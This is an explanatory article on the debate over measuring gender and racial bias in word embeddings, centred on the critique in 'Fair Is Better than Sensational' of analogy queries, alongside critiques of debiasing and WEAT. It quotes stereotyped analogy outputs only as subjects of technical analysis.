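# How "Fair Is Better than Sensational" was received in the debate on measuring bias in word embeddings

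## The argument that analogy code helped to produce the famous biased answers

Word embeddings are lists of numbers that stand for words. A program learns each list, or vector, from the words that appear near a given word in a large body of text, so words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. Engineers have used them in web search, CV-reading software and many other language tools. In the 2010s researchers noticed that the vectors also carry stereotypes about men and women. Much of the best-known evidence consisted of analogies such as "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker" and "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse".

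*Fair Is Better than Sensational: Man Is to Doctor as Woman Is to Doctor*, by Malvina Nissim, Rik van Noord and Rob van der Goot, argued that the famous biased answers are due in good part to the software that answers the analogies and to the people who choose which analogies to test and which answers to publish. The paper circulated online from 2019 and was published in *Computational Linguistics* in June 2020.

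### Analogy queries and the gender direction

An analogy query has the form "A is to B as C is to X", and a program has to find X. Mikolov, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, used such queries to test the word vectors they were building at Google. The classic case starts from the vector for "king", subtracts "man" and adds "woman". The word whose vector lies closest to the result is "queen". In general:

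X = the word d with the highest cos(d, B − A + C)

Here d runs over the whole vocabulary, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and falls as they diverge. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, called this method 3CosAdd. They showed that when every vector has length one, it is the same as:

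X = the word d with the highest cos(d, B) − cos(d, A) + cos(d, C)

3CosAdd therefore looks for a word that is similar to "king" and "woman" but not to "man". Levy and Goldberg also found that one large similarity can outweigh the other two. Asked "London is to England as Baghdad is to X", 3CosAdd gave "Mosul", because "Mosul" is so similar to "Baghdad". Their alternative, 3CosMul, gave "Iraq". It multiplies a word's similarities to "England" and "Baghdad", then divides by its similarity to "London" (plus 0.001, to avoid dividing by zero).

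Mikolov and colleagues wrote a test set of 8,869 semantic questions (Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to Norway) and 10,675 syntactic ones (great is to greater as tough is to tougher), and counted an answer as right only if it matched the expected word exactly. They mentioned in a parenthesis that they discarded the question's words when searching for the answer. Under this rule, called input-word exclusion, A, B and C cannot be returned as X.

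Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, applied the same arithmetic to gender. They studied vectors trained on Google News articles, with 300 numbers for each of 3 million words and phrases. Subtracting "he" from "she" gives a gender direction, and any other word can be scored by how far it lies towards either end. Among occupations, "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" lay furthest towards "she", and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" furthest towards "he". A single pair of gendered words is noisy ("man", for instance, can also mean humankind or be a verb), so for their main measurements they took ten pairs and extracted the direction that the differences largely share.

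"Man Is to Computer Programmer as Woman Is to Homemaker?" takes its title from an analogy query. The system that returned "queen" for "king" returned "homemaker" for "computer programmer". The paper proposed a method of debiasing, which alters the vectors so that words like "nurse" no longer lean toward either gender. But the analogies spread independently of the method. Nissim and colleagues list several research papers and a popular article in *Nature* that passed such examples on to readers who mostly could not check them.

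### Why "doctor" could not be the answer

The analogy critique starts from the fact that the original word2vec program, the popular gensim library and the code of Bolukbasi and colleagues all exclude the input words from the possible answers. Given "man is to doctor as woman is to X", none of them can return "doctor".

The second premise is about what a fair answer would be. For "he is to actor as she is to X", the answer is "actress", and nobody would call that biased. "Doctor" has no feminine form, so if the same query for "doctor" is about grammar, the answer should be "doctor" again. If it is about meaning, no single word is correct, though "doctor" is arguably still the best candidate.

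Together, these two points make the famous result much weaker evidence of bias. The absence of "doctor" from the output cannot show bias, because no set of vectors, however fair, could have produced that answer. "Fair Is Better than Sensational" says that the model "should not be charged with bias for not returning doctor".

One could defend the code's ban on repeated terms by saying that an analogy needs four different terms by definition. Nissim and colleagues accept that this is the traditional view, and that every question in the original test set fits it, but they give cases where it fails. An embedding has one vector per spelling, so the past tense of "split" is the same item as its infinitive, and Singapore the city is the same item as Singapore the country. "Cat is to animal as dog is to animal" also repeats a term and makes sense. Nissim and colleagues conclude that if the fair answer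 is a word that the code forbids, one should not ask the question.

Another problem would remain even without the rule that excludes the input words as answers. The standard test set contains what "Fair Is Better than Sensational" calls factual analogies, in which the first three terms determine the fourth. "Man is to computer programmer as woman is to X" differs because the relation between the first two terms is unstated. Anyone who calls the answer biased should be able to name the unbiased one, but people who ran these queries usually did not name one.

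The relation in an analogy query can be unclear, as the "doctor" example shows. In the preprint of the paper, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) found "gynecologist", "obstetrician" and "midwife" among the ten highest-ranked answers to "man is to doctor as woman is to X". The patients of these professions are women, so the answers may reflect who treats women rather than what jobs women do. With "dog" in place of "woman", the answer was "veterinarian", which likewise names the profession that treats dogs.

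Excluding input words from the answers explains why "doctor" is missing, but not why the answer was "nurse" rather than "physician", which was also available. Bolukbasi and colleagues reported that "he is to doctor as she is to X" gave "nurse" with the original vectors and "physician" after debiasing. The code barred "doctor" both times, so the difference between the two answers must come from the vectors. The argument therefore does not show that the code alone produced the stereotype.

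Mikolov and colleagues had stated the rule, as had Levy and Goldberg, and Bolukbasi and colleagues had explained it in an appendix. Nissim and colleagues acknowledge this but complain that few people knew about the rule, even within the field. They say the reaction to the first version of their paper confirmed this.

### What happened when the input words were allowed

To see how much the rule mattered, Nissim and colleagues changed the code so that it could return any word, then reran the well-known queries on the Google News vectors. They compared 3CosAdd, 3CosMul and a formula Bolukbasi and colleagues had designed to find pairs of words.

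| Query | Method | Standard code | Input words allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| man : doctor :: woman : X | 3CosAdd | gynecologist | doctor |
| | 3CosMul | gynecologist | doctor |
| | Bolukbasi formula | midwife | gynecologist |
| he : doctor :: she : X | 3CosAdd | nurse | doctor |
| | 3CosMul | nurse | doctor |
| | Bolukbasi formula | nurse | nurse |
| man : computer programmer :: woman : X | 3CosAdd | homemaker | computer programmer |
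| | 3CosMul | homemaker | computer programmer |
| | Bolukbasi formula | no answer | schoolteacher |

The stereotyped answers disappear in all three queries with 3CosAdd and 3CosMul. The table also shows that even the standard code does not produce the most quoted version, "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse", from these vectors. It returns "nurse" for the pair he–she and "gynecologist" for man–woman.

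The right-hand column does not prove that the vectors are fair, because the modified code was also much less accurate on the standard test set. "Fair Is Better than Sensational" reports that macro-accuracy, the average of the scores for each category of question, fell from 0.71 to 0.21 for 3CosAdd and from 0.73 to 0.45 for 3CosMul. In most of the new errors, the code returned B, as in "man is to king as woman is to king". In a smaller number it returned C, as in "short is to shorter as new is to new".

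The second form of the 3CosAdd formula shows why. When "doctor" is a candidate for its own query, its similarity to B is exactly 1. The other two terms, its similarity to "woman" minus its similarity to "man", nearly cancel, because "man" and "woman" have similar vectors. So "doctor" scores about 1. For "nurse" to score higher, its similarity to "woman" minus its similarity to "man" must exceed the same difference for "doctor" by more than 1 − cos(nurse, doctor). Even quite strongly stereotyped vectors could fall short of that. "Queen" fails to outscore "king" for the same reason, and no one infers from this that the vectors lack a link between queens and women.

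The analogy query measures bias poorly whether or not the code excludes the input words. If they are excluded, the query cannot return the neutral answer, and if they are allowed, it returns that answer almost by default. "Fair Is Better than Sensational" says only that the unrestricted results are "arguably less biased".

### A formula with other settings to choose

The third method deserves separate treatment, because it was meant to take some of the choice away from the person asking. Bolukbasi and colleagues supplied only a base pair, such as she and he, and had the program score every pair of words x and y in the vocabulary:

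S(x, y) = cos(she − he, x − y) if the distance between x and y is at most δ, and 0 otherwise

A high score means that the step from y to x runs parallel to the step from "he" to "she". The threshold δ keeps the two words close in meaning. Without it the results are useless. The researchers noted that for the vast majority of words the best partner on the "she" side would be "her", because "her" is so feminine. They set δ to 1, which limits the angle between vectors of length one to 60 degrees.

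Ten crowd workers judged whether each of the 150 highest-ranked pairs made sense as an analogy and whether it reflected a gender stereotype. At least five workers saw a stereotype in 29 pairs, including sewing–carpentry and nurse–surgeon. At least five judged 72 pairs appropriate, including queen–king. This is better evidence than a single striking query because the researchers did not pick the professions and they published the whole list with its ratings.

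However, the formula also rules out "doctor", because if x and y are the same word, the difference between them is zero and so is the score. Lifting the ban on input words therefore changes little, and the answer for he–she in the table above is still "nurse". The formula did badly on the standard test set either way, with a macro-accuracy of 0.06 under the usual restrictions and 0.11 without them. This is unsurprising, since it was not designed to answer factual questions.

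Two other settings matter more. One is δ. The other is the size of the vocabulary, which Bolukbasi and colleagues had cut to the 50,000 most frequent entries before filtering it further. Nissim and colleagues varied both for "man is to doctor as woman is to X":

| Threshold | 10,000 entries | 50,000 entries | 100,000 entries | 500,000 entries | All entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.8 | doctors | doctors | gynecologist | gynecologist | gynecologist |
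| δ = 0.9 | nurse | nurse | gynecologist | gynecologist | gynecologist |
| δ = 1.0 | nurse | midwife | gynecologist | gynecologist | gynecologist |
| δ = 1.1 | nurse | midwife | gynecologist | nurse midwife | nurse midwife |
| δ = 1.2 | woman | woman | gynecologist | nurse midwife | nurse midwife |

At the original settings the answer is "midwife". With a slightly lower δ it is "nurse", and with a still lower δ it is "doctors", the plural of the word in the question. "Gynecologist" never appears in the columns for 10,000 and 50,000 entries because it is the 51,839th most frequent entry. "Computer programmer" is also outside the top 50,000, at 57,255, which is why the formula gave no answer for that query under the standard settings. The analogy in the title of the 2016 paper came from 3CosAdd.

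Nissim and colleagues take the spread of answers as a warning. There is no list of correct answers for tuning δ, and neither Bolukbasi and colleagues nor later users of the 50,000-word cutoff explained that number. The warning is fair, but 21 of the table's 25 cells contain "nurse", "midwife", "nurse midwife" or "gynecologist". The exact word depends on the settings, but nearly all of them give a word connected with women. It is less certain that this connection is a stereotype, because "gynecologist" fills 11 of those cells and may reflect only who the patients are.

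### The case of "Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police"

Settings are only part of the problem, since a person still has to choose the query and decide which answer to report. *Fair Is Better than Sensational* illustrates this with *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police* (Manzini, Yao Chong and colleagues, 2019), a paper on race and religion that extended debiasing from two genders to several groups at once. That paper had gained some prominence; the president of the Association for Computational Linguistics showed analogies from it in the opening speech of the association's 2019 conference. According to Nissim and colleagues, its three versions differ only in the analogies.

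In the first version of their paper, Manzini and colleagues meant to query "black is to criminal as caucasian is to X" but mistakenly queried "caucasian is to criminal as black is to X". They found "police" among the answers and reported "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police" as evidence of prejudice against black people, when the vectors had returned "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police". They confirmed the error when asked. This is the most telling episode in the critique, because even the backwards query produced an answer that looked like the expected prejudice. If a query and its inverse can both serve as evidence for one hypothesis, finding a suitable answer in the list proves very little.

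The second version corrected the direction and used six new analogies. Nissim and colleagues could not tell which algorithm had produced them, so they tried all three on the original vectors, five sets trained on Reddit text with different random seeds. 3CosAdd came closest to the reported answers. With input words allowed, five of the six queries would have returned B before the reported answer. In three of the six, the reported word came from further down the top ten. For "asian is to yuppie as caucasian is to X", for example, the reported "hillbilly" ranked fifth on average, behind "yuppie", "knighting", "pasty" and "hipster". The other reported answers ranked higher. "Criminal", the reported answer to "caucasian is to lawful as black is to X", came second on average, directly after "lawful", so it would have come first under the standard rule.

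The third version changed the list again. This time, Nissim and colleagues could not reasonably reproduce four of the six analogies with any of the three algorithms, even when they searched the top ten answers. Under 3CosAdd, "servicemen", reported for "black is to homeless as caucasian is to X", had an average rank of about 212. "Warzone", reported for "christian is to familial as muslim is to X", had an average rank of 7,172. The critics do not claim that the answers were invented, and an algorithm or setting they did not try might explain the mismatch.

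"Fair Is Better than Sensational" also questioned the queries. One asked for the word that relates to "muslim" as "greedy" relates to "jew". The slur is already in the question, and it is hard to say what an unbiased completion would be. To counter selective reporting, the paper recommends that anyone who reports the tenth-ranked answer also print the nine above it.

### What the authors did not claim

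Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot wrote in a footnote that "embeddings do encode human biases", citing four studies, and said in the abstract that the problem needs addressing. But they objected to measuring bias with analogies, which they called "party tricks", a phrase borrowed from Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg. They worried that analogies exaggerate some biases, hide others, and lead people who want to correct the vectors to focus on the wrong thing.

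The objection to the analogy code also does not apply to every result in the 2016 paper. Bolukbasi and colleagues placed occupations along the she–he direction without searching for a single best-matching word, so an exclusion rule could not have affected those results. The occupations' positions correlated with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation is (a rank correlation of 0.51, where 1 would be perfect agreement). They also agreed closely, at 0.81, with positions in a second set of vectors that a different algorithm had learned from web pages.

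## Two critiques from the same year, on debiasing and on association scores

Besides analogy queries, researchers in 2019 had debiasing methods and a statistical test for bias, WEAT. Two papers published that year criticised these tools, and they seem at first to contradict each other on whether debiasing works.

### Stereotyped words stay together after debiasing

In their main debiasing method, Bolukbasi and colleagues subtract from every word that ought to be neutral its projection on the gender direction, the part of its vector that lies along that direction:

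debiased w = w − (w · g) g

Here g is the gender direction, scaled to length one. The method then rescales each vector to length one and adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that a neutral word like "babysit" is equally far from both. In 2018, Jieyu Zhao and colleagues introduced GN-GloVe, which instead trains new vectors and pushes the gender information into the last number of each one, so that users can drop that number.

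Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, argued that both methods mostly hide the bias, because most pairs of words stay about as similar as before. In Bolukbasi and colleagues' data, the average absolute cosine between 327 occupations and the gender direction was 0.08. If two occupations lean the same way by that amount, the gender direction contributes only 0.08 × 0.08, or about 0.006, to their cosine similarity. Even at 0.3 each, it would contribute 0.09. So if "nurse" was close to "receptionist" before debiasing, it will usually be close afterwards.

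To test this, Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words according to the original vectors, leaving out words like "mother" that are gendered by definition. They used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort the debiased vectors into two clusters without using gender labels. If the clusters had nothing to do with gender, they would match the original labels about 50% of the time. In another test, they took the 5,000 most biased words, trained a classifier on 1,000 of them and used it to predict the original gender labels of the other 4,000.

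| Test | Hard debiasing: before | After | GN-GloVe: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier predicts gender | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

"Hard debiasing" is the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues. For GN-GloVe, "before" means ordinary GloVe vectors trained on the same text.

Gonen and Goldberg also proposed a bias measure that does not use the gender direction of the debiased vectors. It is the percentage of male-biased (or female-biased) words among a word's k nearest neighbours. These labels still come from the original vectors. After debiasing, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Among professions, the correlation between this measure and the original bias fell from 0.747 to 0.606 with hard debiasing and from 0.820 to 0.792 with GN-GloVe.

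These results explain why Gonen and Goldberg called analogies "party tricks". They doubted that a program would do much harm by linking a job to the word "she". They were more worried about a CV classifier that isn't given an applicant's gender but learns from past hiring decisions to favor words typical of men's CVs. Such a classifier needs only the similarities between stereotyped words, and debiasing leaves most of those similarities in place.

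The clustering scores may reflect topic rather than gender, though. The most female-biased words included "petite", "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the most male-biased included "rookie", "training camp" and "journeyman". An algorithm that has to make two clusters from such words could score well by separating sport from bodies and clothing, without using gender itself. Bolukbasi and colleagues had made a similar point: "mathematician" and "geometry" both lean male, but they are similar for reasons that have nothing to do with gender. A score of 92.5% therefore does not mean that debiasing removed only a small fraction of the bias. The worry about CVs still applies, because a classifier can discriminate through topics too.

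Bolukbasi and colleagues had already discussed this problem, which they called indirect bias, and had estimated that 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball" came from the gender direction. After debiasing, "receptionist" was no longer among the five occupations closest to the "softball" end of a softball–football scale, so projection does weaken some of these links. Gonen and Goldberg acknowledged the earlier discussion in a footnote, but noted that Bolukbasi and colleagues had not measured how widespread indirect bias was before and after debiasing.

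The clustering test soon became a target for new methods. In *Double-Hard Debias* (2020), Wang, Lin and colleagues suspected that word frequency was distorting the gender direction. When they doubled the sentences containing "boy" in the training text, the length of the boy–girl difference changed by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for man–woman. Their method removes a direction related to frequency before the usual debiasing, and this lowered the clustering accuracy considerably. However, the method tries many directions and keeps the one that gives the lowest clustering accuracy, so this selection partly accounts for a good score on the same test. Four years later, *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) reported that most of the debiasing methods it compared did no better than the original embeddings on a clustering test with professions.

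### What the projection theorem guarantees

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, seem to say the opposite. They proved that, under certain conditions, subtracting the projection gives the same vectors as training on an unbiased body of text.

The proof starts from a known property of two popular training methods, GloVe and the version of word2vec called SGNS (skip-gram with negative sampling). Both implicitly compress a huge table M, in which each cell records how strongly two words occur together. Training gives every word a word vector and a context vector, and the inner product of one word's word vector with another's context vector approximates the cell for the two words. Ethayarajh and colleagues call a word w unbiased with respect to a set of base pairs if, for every pair (x, y) in the set:

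M(w, x) = M(w, y)

With "he" and "she" as the only base pair, "nurse" is unbiased if it occurs equally strongly with both. If the vectors reproduce the table perfectly, each context vector is a fixed multiple λ of the word vector, and so:

M(w, x) − M(w, y) = λ w · (x − y)

Subtracting from w its projection on x − y makes the right-hand side zero, so the two cells become equal.

The result holds only if the vectors reproduce the table exactly, and in practice vectors of a few hundred numbers do not. The vectors must also keep their original lengths, because the table cannot necessarily be rebuilt from rescaled ones. With several base pairs, debiasing must remove the whole space that their differences span. Bolukbasi and colleagues scaled every vector to length one and removed only the main direction shared by ten differences, so their method met neither of the last two conditions. GN-GloVe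 does not project finished vectors. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about either embedding that Gonen and Goldberg tested.

Even if applied perfectly, the method would guarantee neutrality only for the chosen word pairs. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that a word debiased with respect to "man" and "woman" may still be biased with respect to "policeman" and "policewoman". They say this "may explain" why Gonen and Goldberg could still cluster words by gender. The suggestion is reasonable, but they did not test it by repeating the clustering with vectors debiased as their theorem requires.

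Adding more base pairs might not break up the clusters either, because the definition of an unbiased word concerns only how the word occurs with the words in those pairs. "Nurse" and "receptionist" could each occur equally often with "he" and "she" and still appear in very similar sentences, which is enough to keep their vectors close. The two papers are therefore compatible. Gonen and Goldberg even called the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues "a perfect solution" for removing the gender direction from neutral words, but they disputed that removing it was enough.

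### How WEAT can find bias in neutral words

WEAT comes from Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair concepts such as "insect" and "unpleasant". WEAT replaces reaction times with cosines. It takes two sets of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. Each target word w gets a score:

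s(w) = average cos(w, a) over A − average cos(w, b) over B

The effect size is then:

d = (average s over X − average s over Y) / standard deviation of s over all target words

It can range from −2 to 2. To assess significance, the test splits the target words into two equal groups in every possible way and counts how often the difference is larger than the one between the original groups.

The effect size was 1.81 with male and female first names as targets and career and family words as attributes. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues used sets of words because comparisons of single words are noisy, and they took every set from earlier psychological studies. They also found that a closely related score correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in 50 occupations.

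Ethayarajh and colleagues objected to the cosine, which divides by the lengths of the vectors. Suppose that A and B contain one word each, a and b, and that w is unbiased in their sense, so that w · a = w · b. Its score is then:

s(w) = (w · a / ‖w‖) × (1/‖a‖ − 1/‖b‖)

This is zero only if a and b have the same length or w · a is zero. But a vector's length depends on how often the word occurs, so a neutral word can get a biased score just because one attribute word is more common than the other. The error cancels out of the final comparison only if it affects both sets of target words equally.

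Ethayarajh and colleagues thought the problem often went unnoticed with gender, because pairs such as "man" and "woman" have roughly equal frequencies, and were more concerned about sets like "pleasant" and "unpleasant" words. But the frequencies of gendered words can differ a lot too. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) counted 11.8 million uses of "he" and 3.5 million of "she" in English Wikipedia, and nearly twice as many of "man" as of "woman". They then randomly shuffled all the words of Wikipedia, which keeps the frequencies but destroys every real association, and trained new vectors on the result. Common words still leaned male on average, with large effect sizes, when they measured bias with eight female and eight male attribute words from WEAT. This is strong evidence for the frequency objection,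 and it shows that using several attribute words does not solve the problem.

The other objection is about manipulation. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared "door" with "curtain", using a single word for each attribute:

| Attribute words | Difference in scores | Effect size | p-value | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| masculine vs. feminine | 0.021 | 2.0 | 0.0 | "door" more male |
| girlish vs. boyish | −0.042 | −2.0 | 0.5 | inconclusive |
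| woman vs. man | 0.071 | 2.0 | 0.0 | "door" more female |

The result reverses when the attribute words change, and the tiny differences all produce the largest possible effect size. With one word in each target set, the numerator of d is the difference between two scores and the denominator, their standard deviation, is half the size of that difference, so d is always 2 or −2. The p-values are also uninformative, because two words can be split into two groups in only two ways and the test can therefore return only 0 or 0.5. The "inconclusive" row also depends on the order of the attributes. With "boyish" first, the effect size would be 2 and the p-value 0.

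The example is less damaging to WEAT as its inventors used it. The career test has eight names on each side, and those sixteen names can be divided into two equal groups in 12,870 ways, so it is much harder to get a low p-value from arithmetic alone. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues also did not choose the words themselves. The example is a good reason to distrust a WEAT result based on a handful of words the researcher picked, but it does not show that the published results are as easy to reverse.

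Ethayarajh and colleagues concluded that WEAT "systematically overestimates" bias, and others repeated this as a proven fact. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024), for example, cites it as a reason to take WEAT results "with a grain of salt". The proof shows only that WEAT can indicate bias where there is none. An error caused by word frequency could also make a real association look smaller.

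A different distortion arises in many embeddings because the vectors crowd towards a few directions, which affects every cosine. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, corrected for this in seven models and ran ten standard WEAT tests on each. Of the 70 results, 12 lost statistical significance and 10 gained it. On the Google News vectors, the link between gender and career barely changed (from 1.89 to 1.81), while the links between gender and both mathematics and science lost significance. The corrected figures may not be better for those vectors, since the correction improved their agreement with human similarity ratings on one benchmark and worsened it on two.

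### RIPA and the effect of training

As a replacement for WEAT, Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed RIPA, the relational inner product association. For a single base pair (x, y) it is:

RIPA(w) = w · (x − y) / ‖x − y‖

With several pairs, the main direction of their differences replaces x − y. The resulting score closely resembles the projection that Bolukbasi and colleagues used, except that w keeps its original length. For SGNS vectors that reproduce the table perfectly, RIPA equals a constant times log [p(w|x) / p(w|y)]. With "he" and "she" as the pair, for example, it measures how much more likely w is to appear near "he" than near "she".

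Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that the choice of base pair hardly matters for RIPA, so "king" and "queen" would work as well as "man" and "woman". This assumes that the pairs have roughly the same difference vector, but Bolukbasi and colleagues had found that such differences are not parallel.

Because RIPA has a counterpart in word counts, one can ask how much of an association comes from the text and how much from the training. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared the two for SGNS vectors trained on Wikipedia:

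| Words | Strength in the text | Strength in the vectors | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 stereotyped words ("nurse") | 0.253 | 0.450 | +0.197 |
| 164 words gendered by definition ("queen") | 0.231 | 0.522 | +0.291 |
| 200 neutral words ("speed") | 0.125 | 0.119 | −0.006 |

Training strengthened the gender association of stereotyped words but made no significant difference to neutral ones. The association of "nurse" with women grew from 0.190 in the text to 1.047 in the vectors. "Doctor" leaned slightly towards women in the text (0.135), but this association weakened in the vectors (0.059).

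Ethayarajh and colleagues explain the amplification by noting that two words can have similar vectors without occurring together, if they occur with the same other words. "Nurse" can move closer to "woman" in this way. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The calculation uses estimated values for two constants, and the stereotyped words came from a list of biased analogies by Bolukbasi and colleagues. That list included them because another set of vectors had already made them look gendered, whereas the neutral words were a random sample. This selection may explain some of the difference between the two groups.

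### Each critique relies on a tool that another one questions

In 2019, Nissim and colleagues criticized analogy queries, Gonen and Goldberg criticized debiasing, and Ethayarajh and colleagues mainly criticized WEAT. One could accept any of these critiques and reject the others, and the three do not fit together neatly.

Gonen and Goldberg used WEAT as part of their evidence. In both debiased embeddings, male and female first names still differed significantly in their association with family versus career, arts versus mathematics, and arts versus science. First names need not be equally frequent, so the frequency objection applies to these results, though not to the clustering or the classifier.

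Nissim and colleagues cited the published version of the WEAT paper among their evidence that embeddings do contain human biases. They also wrote that Gonen and Goldberg had "shown" analogies to be a poor diagnostic for bias. But none of the experiments in "Lipstick on a Pig" uses an analogy query. The paper's "party tricks" remark is an argument in its closing discussion, and "sensational" is Nissim and colleagues' own word for it.

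The analogy critique and the paper by Ethayarajh and colleagues do not cite each other. Ethayarajh and colleagues treat "doctor is to nurse as man is to woman" as a plain fact about SGNS vectors. They also judged debiasing by how many analogies survived it. With their own method of choosing which words to debias, 94.9% of the strong gender-appropriate analogies survived and 36.7% of the strong stereotyped ones. With the word list of Bolukbasi and colleagues, the figures were 16.5% and 80.0%. The ban on returning input words does not affect this test, because it scores fixed pairs instead of searching for an answer. But the test does depend on a prior judgement about which analogies are biased. Ethayarajh and colleagues used doctor–midwife as one of the pairs that define bias, and "midwife" is among the answers that, according to Nissim and colleagues, may only reflect who the patients are.

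## How later researchers used, extended and misread the critique

Nissim and colleagues posted the first version of their paper in May 2019. Florian Huber, an early reader, was interested in it for reasons unrelated to bias. In July, he wrote a post on the Netherlands eScience Center's blog about "king − man + woman = queen", the example that many courses use to introduce word embeddings. The answer is "king" unless the input words are excluded from the possible answers. Huber called this rule "cheating" and had learned of it from one online course, after seeing many courses and tutorials that didn't mention it. His post reprinted the preprint's table of rerun queries but did not discuss the biased analogies in it.

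In the published version, Nissim and colleagues cited the 2019 speech by the president of the Association for Computational Linguistics as a sign that those analogies were still popular.

### How the paper changed before publication

The preprint made a bolder claim than the published paper. Its abstract described several famous examples of bias as "not supported by the data", but its results fit this claim poorly. When Nissim and colleagues allowed every word as an answer, "homemaker" and "nurse" came second for their queries, directly behind the word from the question. So did "architect", for "she is to interior designer as he is to X". The ordinary code gives these answers, so the vectors do support them in the sense meant by the people who reported them. Some other reported answers ranked lower, such as "brilliant", which came tenth for "she is to lovely as he is to X".

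The preprint also got the formula of Bolukbasi and colleagues backwards. It described the threshold δ as excluding words too close to B, and argued that the method therefore skips harmless answers like "magnificent" until it reaches a more biased one like "brilliant". In fact δ excludes words too far from B, so it could not exclude "magnificent" for being close to "lovely". The published version states the formula correctly and tests it separately from 3CosAdd.

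Other changes made the paper more cautious. The preprint called the unrestricted code "fair" and said that, as far as Nissim and colleagues knew, nobody had evaluated analogies this way before. They later called the code "unconstrained" and credited two earlier papers with finding the same drop in accuracy. The old abstract said that the data failed to support the analogies, while the new one said that people's use of analogies had "exacerbated some possibly non-existing biases and perhaps hidden others". The acknowledgements thank Thomas Manzini, Kai-Wei Chang and Adam Kalai, co-authors of the two papers that the critique mainly discusses, for exchanging ideas.

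One interesting experiment in the preprint later disappeared. Nissim and colleagues had reasoned that if "computer programmer" leads to "homemaker" because of bias, similar words should lead there too. "Homemaker" ranked 2nd for "computer programmer", but 165th for "programmer", 13,374th for "coder", 26,117th for "developer" and 56,646th for "hacker". This shows that the famous result depends heavily on one vocabulary entry. It is weaker evidence that the vectors are free of the stereotype, because the test looked only for "homemaker" and another stereotyped word could have taken its place. The preprint also noted that "developer" has other meanings.

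### Earlier doubts about analogy tests

Several researchers had already found that analogy queries mostly return one of the input words unless the code excludes those words. Their results are easier to follow with the terms in a different order. For "A is to B as C is to X", 3CosAdd adds B and C and subtracts A, so "man is to doctor as woman is to X" gives the same sum as "man is to woman as doctor is to X". In the second order, the method starts at "doctor" and adds the difference between "woman" and "man".

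Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, ran the standard test set without the exclusion rule. In 93% of cases the nearest word was the starting word. Even with the rule in place, the step often mattered little. For plurals, Linzen got 70% of the answers right by ignoring the step and taking the starting word's nearest neighbour, and 45% by taking the step in the opposite direction. Reversing the queries should not have affected accuracy, but on American cities and their states it fell from 69% to 17% when the queries ran from state to city.

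Linzen granted that a person solving an analogy would also rule out the words in the question as answers. But when the code excludes those words, a correct answer is no longer good evidence about the geometry of the vectors.

Schluter (2018), in *The word analogy testing caveat*, found a similar drop with GloVe vectors. With 300-dimensional vectors, accuracy on the standard test set fell from 72% to 19% once the code could return input words. In 99% of the cases where it returned one, that word was the starting word, which is C in the test set's order. This is hard to reconcile with Nissim and colleagues' report that most of their new errors returned B. They used different vectors and did not discuss the discrepancy.

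Schluter also doubted that analogies should work at all. Training puts words with similar contexts near each other, so "Dane", "Frenchman" and "Spaniard" form one group and "Danish", "French" and "Spanish" another. But it doesn't require "Dane" to have the same position relative to "Danish" as "Frenchman" has to "French". Swapping the vectors of "Frenchman" and "Spaniard" would break the analogies without changing the average similarity within the group.

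Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017) had already made a similar argument to the one about "doctor", using an example unrelated to prejudice. In *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, they pointed out that the code cannot solve "snow is to white as sugar is to X", because the right answer, "white", is one of the input words. Nissim and colleagues applied the point to claims about prejudice, where a missing answer can make the vectors look biased.

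Word vectors can contain relations that analogy queries fail to find. Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016), in *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, replaced the single example pair with about fifty. To find the capital of France, their method trains a classifier to recognise capitals, then looks for a word close to "France" that the classifier accepts. On word-formation questions such as "bake" to "baker", 3CosAdd was 11% accurate with one set of vectors, and the new method was 46% accurate with the same set. An analogy query could likewise miss a stereotype that the vectors contain.

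Critics had often left it unclear whether they were faulting the vectors or the test. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, tried to separate the two by measuring whether the vector offsets within correctly matched pairs (France to Paris, China to Beijing) are more parallel than those within shuffled pairs (France to Beijing, China to Paris). They were in several popular embeddings, and Fournier and colleagues concluded that the vectors do encode regular relations between words, but that researchers should stop using the standard analogy test to look for them.

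### Whether similarity explains "homemaker"

In *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020) went further than Nissim and colleagues and argued that the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker" is due to the similarity of the words, not to gender bias.

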